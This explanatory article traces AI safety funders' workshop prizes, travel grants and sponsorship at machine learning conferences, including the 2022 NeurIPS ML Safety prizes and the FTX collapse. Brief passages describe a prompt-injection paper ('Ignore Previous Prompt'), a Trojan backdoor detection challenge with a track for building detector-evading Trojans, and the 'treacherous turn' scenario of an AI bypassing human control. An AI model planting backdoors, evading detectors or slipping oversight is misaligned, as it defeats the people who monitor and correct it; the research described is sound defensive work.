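# Prize money and sponsorship from AI safety funders at machine learning conference workshops

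## How conference workshops work and what outside money pays for

Machine learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences. Three of the largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each sets aside two days for workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single research area. Independent groups of researchers propose and run the workshops, and each workshop has its own call for papers.

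Philanthropies and nonprofits concerned with AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have funded some of these workshops. Most publicly recorded grants range from a few thousand to tens of thousands of dollars, and they have paid for best-paper prizes, travel and event costs. The best-known example is the $100,000 in prizes at the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022. The funders hoped to draw more researchers into safety work, but they may instead have paid people who were already doing it. There is little public evidence on this.

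### Who runs a workshop and who judges the papers

A conference controls the reviewing in its main track. NeurIPS limits papers to nine pages of content, requires a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics, and hides authors' names from reviewers (*Main Track Handbook*, 2026).

A workshop starts with a proposal. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) calls for up to three pages on the topic, speakers and logistics, and up to two more on the organisers, with a limit of eight organisers. Reviewers assess the proposal, and the workshop chairs decide whether to accept it. The organisers of an accepted workshop then control most of the process. They advertise the call for papers, recruit reviewers, accept or reject papers, and choose the winners of any prize.

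Workshop slots are scarce. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals for its 2026 meeting. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) reports that ICML received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44. Neu and Paquette, ICML's workshop chairs, made every decision without outside reviewers. They cut the field to about 70 proposals, all of which they expected would have made great workshops, then chose among them using side-by-side comparison and their "personal taste as scientists". None of the three conferences lists sponsorship among its published selection criteria, so at least on paper a funder cannot buy a place. ICML's 2026 call even uses "AI Safety" as its example of a topic too common to make a proposal stand out.

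Workshops review papers much more lightly than the main track does. In *Your NeurIPS Workshop was Accepted*, a guide on the conference's own blog, McAllister and Gal (2023) tell organisers that reviewing is optional, that some workshops check little beyond fit and correctness, and that workshops generally accept 50–90% of submissions. They suggest setting the deadline just after the main conference announces its decisions, to attract papers it rejected. They also advise organisers to consider overruling a reviewer who wants to reject a new and relevant idea because of weak experiments. The 2026 guidance is a little stricter, and Zamzmi and colleagues want enough reviewers for each paper to get three reviews.

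Most workshop papers are also "non-archival", meaning they don't appear in formal proceedings. Conferences and journals often refuse work already published in proceedings, but NeurIPS makes all its workshop papers non-archival, so an author can show an early version in December and send the full paper to a conference the next year. Some computer vision conferences, however, count a peer-reviewed workshop paper of more than four pages as a prior publication, which is why McAllister and Gal recommend allowing shorter submissions. According to its *Submission instructions and review process*, the NeurIPS workshop ML4PhysicalSciences also lets authors submit short versions of papers they have already published in, for example, a physics journal. But NeurIPS tells workshops to keep out work already published at machine learning conferences.

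A workshop award carries less weight than a main-track one because the field is smaller and the organisers pick the judges. Much of the competing work is preliminary, and some of it has been rejected by the main track. This low standing has an advantage for funders, because authors give up little by entering. A researcher with a suitable draft can submit it and still publish the paper somewhere more prestigious. But the ease of entering also makes it hard to judge what a prize achieved, since the winning paper might have been written without it.

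### What the conferences pay for, and their rules on sponsors

A workshop needs no outside money for the basics. In *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) promise each workshop a room, standard microphones, space for posters, streaming and recording, and five free registrations for the full conference. ICML offers much the same, including five registrations. ICLR gave four in 2026 and keeps that number in its 2027 call.

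NeurIPS does not pay for travel for workshop organisers or speakers, and ICML does not pay for speakers' travel. Both note that some past workshops found external funding to bring in outside speakers. Both also state in their calls that "organizers/sponsors" pay for catering, extra furniture and similar items.

That phrase is nearly all the current rules contain on sponsors, and neither call mentions prizes. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou, 2025), its 2026 version and *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* (Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, 2025) are longer, but none has a clause on sponsors or awards. All three do regulate conflicts of interest. Organisers may not give talks at their own workshops and should not assess submissions from their own institution. NeurIPS in 2026 also bars organisers and their students from submitting. These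 rules cover employers and personal ties, but not whether a funder may help pick the winners or restrict a prize to papers on a question the funder cares about.

NeurIPS (2019) told workshop organisers in its FAQ to handle any outside funding independently of the conference, and McAllister and Gal repeated the point four years later. By contrast, FAccT (2023), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, formally reviewed its sponsorship policy. The reviewers compared other conferences' policies and drew on literature about technology companies' influence over ethics research. They could find no policy for the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which is closely related to FAccT.

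So the scrutiny falls to organisers, who are often junior. McAllister's *Workshop organization guide*, the longer original of the NeurIPS post, advises them to find out early what conditions a sponsor wants to attach. Some sponsors require the winner to come from a university. Some cannot send hardware to certain countries and are reluctant to say so in writing. McAllister advises refusing the sponsorship if a sponsor asks organisers to check with it before choosing a winner. By that standard, organisers can accept conditions that every entrant can read in the call for papers, but not a private veto over the winner.

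Organisers generally cannot keep sponsors' money in a personal bank account, and a university may charge a fee to hold it. McAllister finds it easiest to have sponsors pay recipients directly.

### Prizes, travel grants and running costs

Some organisers expect best-paper prizes to attract submissions. The ICML 2026 workshop *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026) planned several best-paper awards "to encourage submissions", though it had not yet secured a sponsor for the prize money. McAllister and Gal doubt that prizes have this effect, because they think researchers want to submit anyway and the best papers often come from labs that already have plenty of money. They give no data for this opinion, though McAllister had by then co-organised about a dozen workshops. They also apply it only to prizes no larger than the cost of the trip to the workshop, and several of the AI safety prizes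 were larger than that.

The incentive a prize gives an author depends on the chance of winning as well as the amount. Suppose a workshop offers three prizes of $10,000 and fifty papers compete on equal terms. The expected value of entering is 3 × $10,000 ÷ 50, or $600. That is a fair return on an afternoon spent reformatting a finished draft, but a poor one on six months of new research. Prizes of this size should therefore attract existing papers far more readily than they prompt new ones, unless the publicity or honour gives authors a further reason to start new work.

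A funder can partly avoid this problem with a conditional prize, open only to papers that address a question or threat the funder names. The author then has to change something to qualify. The change may be only a few added pages, as with the half of the NeurIPS 2022 money that rewarded authors for explaining how their work related to existential risk.

Travel money can determine whether a student whose lab has no budget gets to present their work and meet people. It will rarely cause a paper to be written, since authors usually need it only after a paper is accepted. McAllister and Gal would rather see sponsors fund travel awards based on financial need than prizes. Conferences and affiliated groups already cover some attendance costs. Workshop authors can apply to ICLR for financial assistance, and Women in Machine Learning (WiML) offers to pay ICML registration fees for selected participants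 in its 2026 symposium. Travel grants also bring in speakers from outside the field whom a conference would not otherwise pay to hear.

Conferences provide enough for free that an accepted workshop will seldom need outside money for running costs in order to take place, so the money more likely pays for a bigger event or better catering. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Governance Workshop* (2025) lists $56,915 towards a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML in July 2025, to bring machine learning researchers together with policy experts. The grant was awarded in May. ICML notified its 2026 organisers in March, so if the 2025 calendar was similar, this workshop already had its slot by then. The public entry has no budget, so it is unclear how much went on flights and how much on the room.

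Workshop prizes differ from the prizes of conference competitions, in which the organisers set a task, supply data and a scoring method, and rank entrants by how well their systems perform. In its May newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) told reviewers to judge competition proposals "as infrastructure for advancing the field, not as research papers", with the task, the data and the evaluation protocol among the main criteria. When the task is new, nobody has a solution yet, so the prize has to pay for new work. McAllister is sceptical about workshop prizes, but he thinks competitions usually need prize money to attract initial interest. Workshops can host competitions, though in machine learning they seldom do. He counted 2% of NeurIPS workshops doing so in 2021, against 54% at the computer vision conference CVPR.

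### The funders and what they wanted from academics

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who thought advanced AI might pose such a risk saw too few researchers working to reduce it. Spending meant to increase the number or skill of people in a research area is called field-building, and machine learning conferences were an obvious place to try it because people with the right technical skills were already there. McAllister gives another reason to run a workshop, which is that it lets the organisers steer a research community's attention towards ideas they think it has neglected. Existential risk was a clear candidate in 2022, when the organisers of the ML Safety workshop believed theirs was the first at a top machine learning conference to discuss it explicitly.

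Several funders recur in this history. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large US grantmaker with a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and it recommended the ICML governance grant above. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, gave the NeurIPS 2022 workshop awards and later modelled the awards' effect. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes mostly small grants, many to individuals. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

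The FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses financed, lasted from February to November 2022 and spent quickly. In a mid-year update, it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Some of the money went through regranting, in which a funder lets chosen people recommend how to grant it. More than 100 regrantors had budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Staff screened their recommendations mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. Of the 168 grants and investments made this way, 110 were under $50,000.

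Sums of that size suit a workshop, and a regrantor who knew the field could spot an opening that a foundation's staff would miss. One such grant provided $30,000 for three prizes at a workshop of the computer vision conference ECCV. The prizes were for papers on adversarial robustness, the study of how to make systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. Another grant provided $50,000 for a competition at NeurIPS. Adversarial robustness was already an established topic, but the fund wanted papers with more bearing on long-term threats than usual. This was closer to redirecting a neighbouring field than to recruiting researchers with no connection to the subject.

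The FTX Future Fund judged its regranting partly by whether it brought in new people, and in mid-2022 the fund saw "Promising signs, but too early to tell". Its open call for applications had been less successful at this, since most of the proposals the fund liked came from people who already worked in its areas of interest or belonged to the effective altruism community. The fund planned a more systematic review of regranting after October, but FTX collapsed in November.

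## The grants on record from 2020 to 2026

Apart from the 2022 prizes, public records list only a handful of grants for AI safety events inside machine learning conferences, most of them from Open Philanthropy. In 2020 and 2021 it gave about $3,000 at a time. From 2023 the grants were larger, mostly tens of thousands of dollars and in one case more than $100,000, but most of that money went toward running workshops and competitions. Only one grant, for $3,500, was clearly for best-paper prizes at a workshop.

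### Small grants up to 2021

The practice is a little older than 2020. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists a grant of $2,539 to Stanford University for a workshop on machine learning and computer security. The entry is undated, but it uses the abbreviation NIPS, which the conference replaced with NeurIPS in 2018.

In May 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $3,500 to ICLR for best-paper awards at a virtual workshop, "Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning". In 2021 it recommended $3,000 to ICLR for a workshop on security and safety in machine learning systems. Open Philanthropy wanted the second workshop to bring together experts in machine learning, computer security and AI safety, but did not say what the $3,000 would pay for. Both grants went to the conference itself, so the workshop organisers did not have to find an account to hold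 the money.

Open Philanthropy's early grants were similar in size to ordinary conference sponsorship from academic sponsors with no particular interest in AI safety. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* (AIJ, 2026) lists $4,000 for the LatinX in AI workshop at NeurIPS 2025 and $5,000 for that year's conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Most of its other event grants are between $2,500 and $5,000. It also gave $10,000 for a best-paper award at KR, a conference on knowledge representation, to cover 2026 to 2030, or about $2,000 a year.

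### Larger grants from 2023

The largest grant on record was $134,175, which the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gave to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a contest at NeurIPS 2023. CAIF is a charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. The organisers added new scenarios to Melting Pot, an existing set of tests in which several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents' interests partly conflicted in the new scenarios, and entrants had to build agents that could bargain and keep commitments with partners they had never met. According to CAIF, 117 teams made 672 submissions and competed for $10,000.

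The cash prizes come to about $85 per team, so they alone are unlikely to explain the turnout. AIcrowd's *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a page on the platform that hosted the contest, also lists $10,000 in travel grants and $50,000 in compute credits for training the agents. It is unclear whether the cash prizes came out of the MIT grant. If they did, they made up about 7% of it, and much of the rest presumably paid for writing the new scenarios and running the contest.

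Open Philanthropy also recommended $30,000 to Virtue AI, an AI security company, for research prizes at the NeurIPS 2024 Competition for LLM and Agent Safety. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system behind chatbots, and agents use them to carry out tasks. The FTX Future Fund gave the same amount in prize money to the ECCV workshop in 2022.

The technical AI governance workshop at ICML 2025 received two grants totaling $69,460. The $56,915 grant already mentioned went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that handles money and administration for academic researchers. A month later, in June 2025, ICML itself received another $12,545 for the workshop, according to Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop*. The workshop ran from nine to five on a single Saturday, according to the schedule in *Workshop on Technical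 AI Governance* (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025).

Both grants came through an open request for proposals on AI governance, so the organisers or BERI probably approached the funder with a plan. The payment to ICML may have covered catering or extra registrations, but this is a guess, since neither entry includes a budget.

The workshop returned in 2026. Soder and Wei argued in their proposal, *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, that the field still lacked a consistent venue of its own. They name no funder in the abstract.

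CAIF sponsored another ICML workshop that year, *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026). It funded a prize for the best paper on cooperative AI, one of the workshop's two special themes, and travel support for authors with accepted papers on that theme. The prize was mildly conditional, since authors could submit papers on any of the workshop's topics but only a paper on cooperative AI could win it. This condition was public, but the size of the prize was not.

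The table below lists these grants and sponsorships, without the 2022 prizes.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Event | Sum | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Open Philanthropy | ICLR | Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning workshop | $3,500 | Best-paper awards |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | ICLR | Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems workshop | $3,000 | General support |
| 2023–24 | Cooperative AI Foundation | MIT | Melting Pot contest, NeurIPS 2023 | $134,175 | Developing and running the contest |
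| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Virtue AI | Competition for LLM and Agent Safety, NeurIPS 2024 | $30,000 | Competition prizes |
| May 2025 | Open Philanthropy, through Good Ventures | BERI | Technical AI governance workshop, ICML 2025 | $56,915 | General support |
| June 2025 | Open Philanthropy, through Good Ventures | ICML | Same workshop | $12,545 | General support |
| July 2026 | Cooperative AI Foundation | Workshop authors | Trustworthy AI for Good, ICML 2026 | Not public | Prize and travel for papers on cooperative AI |

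### The typical grant and how the sums changed

The six grants with a known amount total $240,135. Their median is about $21,000, though none of them was close to that amount. Two grants to workshops in 2020 or 2021 were about $3,000 each, one grant was $12,545, and three grants to events from 2023 onward ranged from $30,000 to $134,175.

The two competitions received 68% of the money. The $3,500 for best-paper awards in 2020 is about 1.5% of the total, and all prizes together make up at most 18%, even if the Melting Pot cash came out of CAIF's grant. The MIT contest is large enough to distort these shares. Without it, the governance workshop accounts for about two thirds of the remaining money and prizes for just under a third.

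Open Philanthropy's spending per workshop rose about twentyfold between 2021 and 2025. Some of that rise reflects the cost of meeting in person. ICLR was online in 2020 and 2021, so there were no flights or lunches to pay for, whereas the governance workshop brought people to Vancouver. The three workshops also had different aims, and three are too few to establish a trend.

Best-paper prizes rose from $3,500 in 2020 to $100,000 at one NeurIPS workshop in 2022. No amount is public for any later workshop prize from a safety funder. The collapse of FTX removed one funder that had liked such prizes. Others may have lost interest, or may have kept paying without publishing the amounts, as CAIF did in 2026.

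Open Philanthropy also funded an event held separately from the conferences. It recommended $166,500 to FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, for a two-day workshop just before NeurIPS 2023 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. This grant is larger than Open Philanthropy's five grants in the table combined, which total $105,960. The series has continued, and *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) describes an edition on the two days before NeurIPS 2025, with talks, breakout discussions and one-to-one conversations.

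A stand-alone event needs no slot from the conference, and its organisers can choose whom to invite, but the funder has to pay for everything the conference would have provided free. The cost of these events varies widely. Open Philanthropy recommended $50,000 for a workshop on human-level AI at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and put the cost of an in-person AI governance workshop run by the think tank Rethink Priorities at $302,390. The $69,460 for the ICML governance workshop falls within that range, near the bottom, even though ICML supplied the room and equipment. Travel costs are the most likely explanation.

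These sums are all small compared with what funders pay for research. Of the twelve grants on CAIF's list in December 2024, only the one for the Melting Pot contest funded a conference event. The others paid for research projects and new labs, and several were for $400,000 or more. According to Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* (2026), the latest call from Schmidt Sciences, a US philanthropy, offers up to $1 million for smaller projects and up to $5 million for larger ones, over three years. One of the smaller projects could receive four times the total of all the grants in the table.

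### Who got travel money, and how much

Conferences' own financial aid often excludes travel. In 2026, ICML's in-person awards covered only registration and seven nights in a hotel. Applications closed on 18 May, but the workshop *Trustworthy AI for Good* didn't tell authors whether it had accepted their papers until 1 June, so the organisers urged everyone to apply without waiting for a decision.

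The same workshop had two travel funds of its own, one from CAIF for authors with accepted papers on cooperative AI and a general one for under-represented groups. The organisers told applicants to look for money elsewhere if they had heard nothing by the time decisions went out, so there was not enough for everyone. They did not publish the size of the awards or the number of recipients.

Evžen Wybitul, a student at ETH Zurich, presented a paper at the 2025 governance workshop on using access controls to limit the misuse of AI models. His lab could not pay for the trip because he was the sole author. In *Retroactive*, Wybitul puts the cost at $2,300: $550 for a student ticket, $1,200 for flights from Prague and $550 for accommodation. The workshop gave him $1,000, and he raised the remaining $1,300 afterwards on Manifund, a website where people post projects for donors to fund.

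The Manifund grant spared Wybitul an expense, but he had already decided to go to Vancouver despite the strain on his finances. He had already worked on a safety project with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, and was moving from technical safety research into governance. He says conversations at the workshop helped him plan his PhD, and he called the conference, his first, a significant milestone for his career.

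Other travel grants look similar in size. Longterm Wiki's *Travel grant to present AI safety paper at ACM FAccT* lists about $1,600 from Manifund for one trip, though the site flags the entry as needing attention. Another researcher asked donors on Manifund for $5,000 towards a longer tour that included ICLR 2025. Of that, $300 was for the flight from Japan to Singapore and $1,000 was for six nights there.

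The $100,000 in prizes at NeurIPS 2022 would have sent about 43 people to a conference at Wybitul's rate of $2,300 a trip. McAllister and Gal prefer paying for people to attend.

Travel is sometimes one item in a larger grant. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $26,000 for a small workshop on AI alignment and social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. According to Longterm Wiki's *University of California, Berkeley — AI Alignment Workshop*, the money would also let a co-organiser, Jobst Heitzig, attend three machine learning conferences. The grant is not broken down between the workshop and his travel.

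The Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports list few travel grants. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grantees since January 2022, and none of its entries for grants up to March 2023 mentions NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The listed grants include $1,600 for someone to attend a conference and meet people at an effective altruism hub, and $5,550 for two cybersecurity conferences. In April 2023 the fund also approved $1,500 for a researcher to take part in a symposium on AI safety at Oxford and $10,840 for travel to a workshop on AI consciousness.

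The fund may have been too slow for workshop authors. Its median response time in this period was 29 days. An author who heard from *Trustworthy AI for Good* on 1 June 2026 had 39 days until the workshop, so a 29-day wait for the fund's reply would have left ten days to book an intercontinental flight. The fund's larger research stipends could also have covered conference trips that are not listed in the grant records.

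### What the public record leaves out

Some grants are missing from the record because the recipients wanted privacy. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explain in *December 2021* that public reports are optional for the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees, who also see the text before publication. In the following period, 52 of the 327 grantees opted out. They received a total of $1.41 million, an average of about $27,000 each.

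Other grants are hard to classify. Open Philanthropy recommended $7,000 to Simon McGregor for a workshop on AI risk, but the grant description doesn't include a date or name a conference, and the workshop may not have been connected to one. Event money can also be part of a larger grant. Open Philanthropy gave CAIS $1,433,000 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes for competitions at NeurIPS 2022, with no figure for any of the three.

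Prizes are often recorded with a named winner but no amount. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety nonprofit, records a best-paper award for Naci Cankaya's work on checking what monitored AI chips are running. The award came from the second governance workshop at ICML. The summary gives no sum, and the award may have carried no money.

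Imperial College London's *Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022* (2022) describes poster prizes funded by the Long-Term Future Fund at a stand-alone meeting in London. Three posters shared first prize and seven shared second, again with no amounts given. The fund's list of grants has no entry for these prizes. The money may have come from a grant with a vaguer label, such as the $6,350 the fund gave an Imperial PhD student that June for research and "community building", or from one of the grants it kept private.

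Money that organisers pass on to authors is the hardest to trace. Wybitul mentioned his $1,000 travel award from the governance workshop because he was still $1,300 short, and this may be the only public record of the workshop's travel awards. Small awards like this are the most likely to go unrecorded, so the typical payment was probably well below the table's median of $21,000.

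## The 2022 prizes: conditions, winners and who paid

The organisers of the 2022 prizes published their rules, sums and deadlines in advance, so the offers are much easier to document than the small awards that workshops pass on to authors. The payments are harder to trace because the FTX Future Fund was supposed to pay for four sets of prizes, worth $190,000 in total, and FTX collapsed in November, four weeks before the workshop with the largest set.

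### The NeurIPS ML Safety workshop

Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, organised the ML Safety workshop with Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. They announced it on 26 July 2022, took submissions until 30 September and held it online on 9 December. Authors therefore had 66 days to prepare a paper, which is enough to finish a draft or add an appendix to one but tight for a new experimental project.

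In *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, Hendrycks, Krakovna and colleagues invited work in four areas. Robustness research helps systems cope with adversaries and highly unusual situations. Monitoring detects anomalies, malicious use and functions that a model's developers did not intend. Alignment means building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and safely pursue them. Systemic safety uses machine learning to reduce wider risks in how people handle AI systems, for instance by defending against cyberattacks or improving public servants' decisions.

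These areas were broad enough to include a lot of ordinary machine learning. One accepted paper proposed a way to train image classifiers when some categories have few examples, and another proved a result about the limits of robust learning. Other papers came much more directly from debates about AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn, Eric Landgrebe and Elizabeth Barnes surveyed about 1,000 US workers on how society should resolve moral disagreements, to see whether people would support aligning AI with a process of reflection instead of with individual beliefs.

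Half of the $100,000 was for the best papers and half was for x-risk analyses. To win money from the second half, authors had to explain adequately how their work related to existential risk from AI and engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies for reducing them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide published that June, included a template. The announcement did not define "adequately" and did not bar a paper from winning money from both halves.

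The rule required authors to engage with the arguments, so read literally, it allowed a paper that explained why a standard argument for existential risk was wrong. The ML Safety Newsletter, which CAIS runs, described the condition a little differently, saying the money was for papers that discussed how they related to "the reduction of catastrophic or existential risks from AI". Adding "catastrophic" makes the condition easier to meet, since a disaster can be catastrophic without threatening humanity's survival. But "reduction" seems to imply that the research helps, which would make it harder for a sceptical analysis to qualify. It is unclear which wording the judges used.

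The workshop's prizes were not especially large compared with others offered that autumn. The same issue of the newsletter advertised $250,000 for finding tasks at which language models get worse as they grow, $625,000 for a competition on forecasting world events, and individual prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that informed the Future Fund's assumptions about AI.

The seven-hour programme had six invited talks, two 45-minute poster sessions and a panel. Most speakers presented technical research, on subjects such as robots' representations of human preferences and how to edit what a model knows. Sam Bowman's talk, "What's the deal with AI safety?", sounds like an introduction for people new to the subject.

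At least two papers won best-paper awards. In one, Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate studied how to stop an AI agent from causing unwanted side effects while still letting it complete its task (University of Oxford, *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*). *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), the other known winner, is about attacks that make a language model disregard its instructions.

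Neither announcement gives the amount, and no full list of winners and amounts appears to be public. If the organisers divided the $50,000 equally, each of these two papers received $25,000, or less if there were other winners. The recipients of the x-risk half are even harder to identify. The workshop was online, so winners did not need the money for travel.

### Two narrower prizes at ECCV

Two workshops at the computer vision conference ECCV in October 2022 offered prizes funded by the Future Fund's regranting programme. Both set technical conditions for the prizes that made many of the papers they had invited ineligible.

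The AROW workshop (2022), short for Adversarial Robustness in the Real World, offered three best-paper awards of $10,000 each. It required winning papers to study threats "beyond small l_p perturbations". An adversarial attack adds some change δ to an image so that a model misreads it. Researchers usually limit the size of this change by requiring

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Here δᵢ is the change to one pixel value and ε is the limit. With p = 2, ε limits the overall size of the change, calculated the way ordinary distance combines movement in several directions. As p increases, the largest single change dominates the sum, so when p is infinite, no pixel value may change by more than ε. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference between the two images.

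This limit lets everybody test models against the same standard, but a real attacker has no reason to respect it. The workshop's examples of eligible threats were fog and snow effects optimised to fool a model, patches placed in an image, and elastic distortions. The organisers wanted the best papers to study attacks that people can see, attacks whose form the defender does not know beforehand, or both. Unknown attacks are hard to defend against because a common defence is to train a model on examples of the attack, which is impossible if nobody has thought of it yet.

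According to the University of Stuttgart's *VIS(US) Members at ECCV 2022* (2022), Jenny Schmalfuss, Lukas Mehl and Andrés Bruhn won a best-paper award for an attack on neural networks that estimate how objects move between video frames. The attack adds snowflakes to the video, positioned so that they can make a network detect no motion where something is moving. It worked best on methods that had previously resisted small l_p perturbations. This supports the funder's condition, because protection against the standard attack did not carry over to the snow attack and may even have made networks more vulnerable to it.

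Schmalfuss and Bruhn also had a paper with Philipp Scholze in ECCV's main programme, on attacking the same kind of network. They limited the l₂ size of the change and studied changes too small to notice. The paper was among the 2.7% of submissions selected for oral presentation, but it probably would not have met the AROW prize condition.

The prize may not have prompted the snow paper, although the organisers had listed snow as an example. The group already worked on attacks against motion estimation and may have started the paper before it heard of the prize. The call set a deadline of 1 August. At the advertised rate, the group would have won $10,000, but the University of Stuttgart does not mention money.

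The second workshop was on uncertainty quantification, or how a vision system can estimate its own chance of being wrong. UNCV 2022's *Call for Papers* (2022) offered a single $10,000 award for work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An image classifier normally assigns every picture to one of the fixed categories it learned, even when the picture shows something it has never encountered. An OOD detector tries to flag such pictures so that the system or a person can give the answer less weight.

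To win, a paper had to study this problem on at least one of three datasets: Species, OpenImage-O or ImageNet-O. It also had to include at least one model with an accuracy below 82% that was trained only on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Authors could report results for stronger models as well. The organisers did not explain the 82% ceiling. They may have wanted to stop authors from getting good results just by using a bigger model or more training data, rather than a better detection method. A ceiling would also help university groups that could not afford the largest models.

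This condition was much narrower than AROW's. The workshop also invited papers on predicting failures, on combining several models and on links between neural networks and older statistical methods, but none of these could win the award without experiments on the right kind of data. An author who already had an OOD detector could qualify by running it on one of the named datasets, which is far less work than inventing a new attack. The x-risk condition at NeurIPS was even easier to meet, since it didn't require any experiments. It is unclear who won the UNCV award.

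### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge was part of NeurIPS's own competition programme and had a $50,000 prize pool. A neural Trojan is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a network. The network works normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in one part of an image, and then produces whatever output the attacker chose. Ordinary testing may miss it because the tester does not know the trigger.

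The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), whose organisers included Mantas Mazeika and Hendrycks, describes Trojans as the closest modern analogue to a "treacherous turn". In that scenario, a future AI system might behave well while people could still correct it, then bypass human control once it had enough power. Companies also have a more immediate reason to care about Trojans, since an attacker could upload a compromised network to a public model library for others to download.

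In the main detection track, entrants received 3,000 networks and had to work out which half contained Trojans. They could also compete to identify the output that a Trojan would produce, or to locate its trigger. In a fourth track, they built their own Trojans and tried to evade the organisers' detectors. In the final round, entrants had to detect Trojans produced by one of the best of these evasive methods.

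The table takes the prize sums from the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* (2022) and the results from *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023). A baseline is an existing method that the organisers ran for comparison.

| Track | First, second and third prizes | Measure | Best baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Trojans | $10,000, $5,000, $2,000 | AUROC | 73.7 | 99.98 |
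| Predicting the Trojan's output | $5,000, $2,000, $1,000 | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locating the trigger | $5,000, $2,000, $1,000 | Overlap with the true trigger | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Building evasive Trojans | $5,000, $2,000, $1,000 | AUROC of the detectors, lower is better | 73.9 | 49.3 |
| Final round of detection | $3,000, $1,000, $500 | AUROC | 60.3 | 100 |

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojaned network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. The prizes in the table add up to $45,500. The organisers also offered special awards of $500, including some for methods that needed few training networks and some for teams that had entered with a $100 computing grant.

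Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 made a total of 1,210 submissions. The organisers had designed their Trojans to be hard to find, and existing detectors did badly on them, but the best entrants found nearly all of them. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a Trojan that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to catch. The experiments used small image networks, so this result may not hold for larger systems or language models.

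The evasive track's scoring had a flaw. Two of the detectors were fixed, and entrants had an incentive to push those detectors' AUROC below 50. But a detector that is wrong more often than chance is still informative, because the user can reverse its answers. After allowing for this, the organisers found that every winning method still beat their baseline.

The organisers released the training networks only in July, so entrants had to do at least some new work to compete. Winners had to give the organisers their methods, code and models, which let the organisers check the results and write them up. The first-place teams were invited to co-author the summary paper and received a free registration. The organisers could not send money to Russia, so a winning team there could receive only the non-cash part of the prize.

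### Who paid after FTX collapsed

The FTX Future Fund was the original source of money for all four sets of prizes. Both ECCV workshops named its regranting programme as their sponsor, and the NeurIPS workshop's organisers advertised the fund as their sponsor. The fund's mid-2022 list of regrants includes $50,000 for prizes at a NeurIPS competition, which was the Trojan challenge.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Four days later, *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the fund's leadership had resigned and did not expect it to honour most of its current grants. The article mentioned prizes at NeurIPS among the fund's commitments. The table lists what is known about each prize.

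| Prize | Sum | Event | Likely source of the money in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AROW workshop, ECCV | $30,000 | 23 October | Unclear, possibly Open Philanthropy |
| UNCV workshop, ECCV | $10,000 | October | Unclear |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, NeurIPS | $50,000 | Ended 4 November | Open Philanthropy, according to the organisers |
| ML Safety workshop, NeurIPS | $100,000 | 9 December | Probably Open Philanthropy, through CAIS |

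The evidence is strongest for the Trojan challenge. Mazeika and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, "who provided the prize fund", and the competition's website also credits it as sponsor. Neither source mentions the Future Fund. The two records would be consistent if the Future Fund committed the money in the summer and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the collapse.

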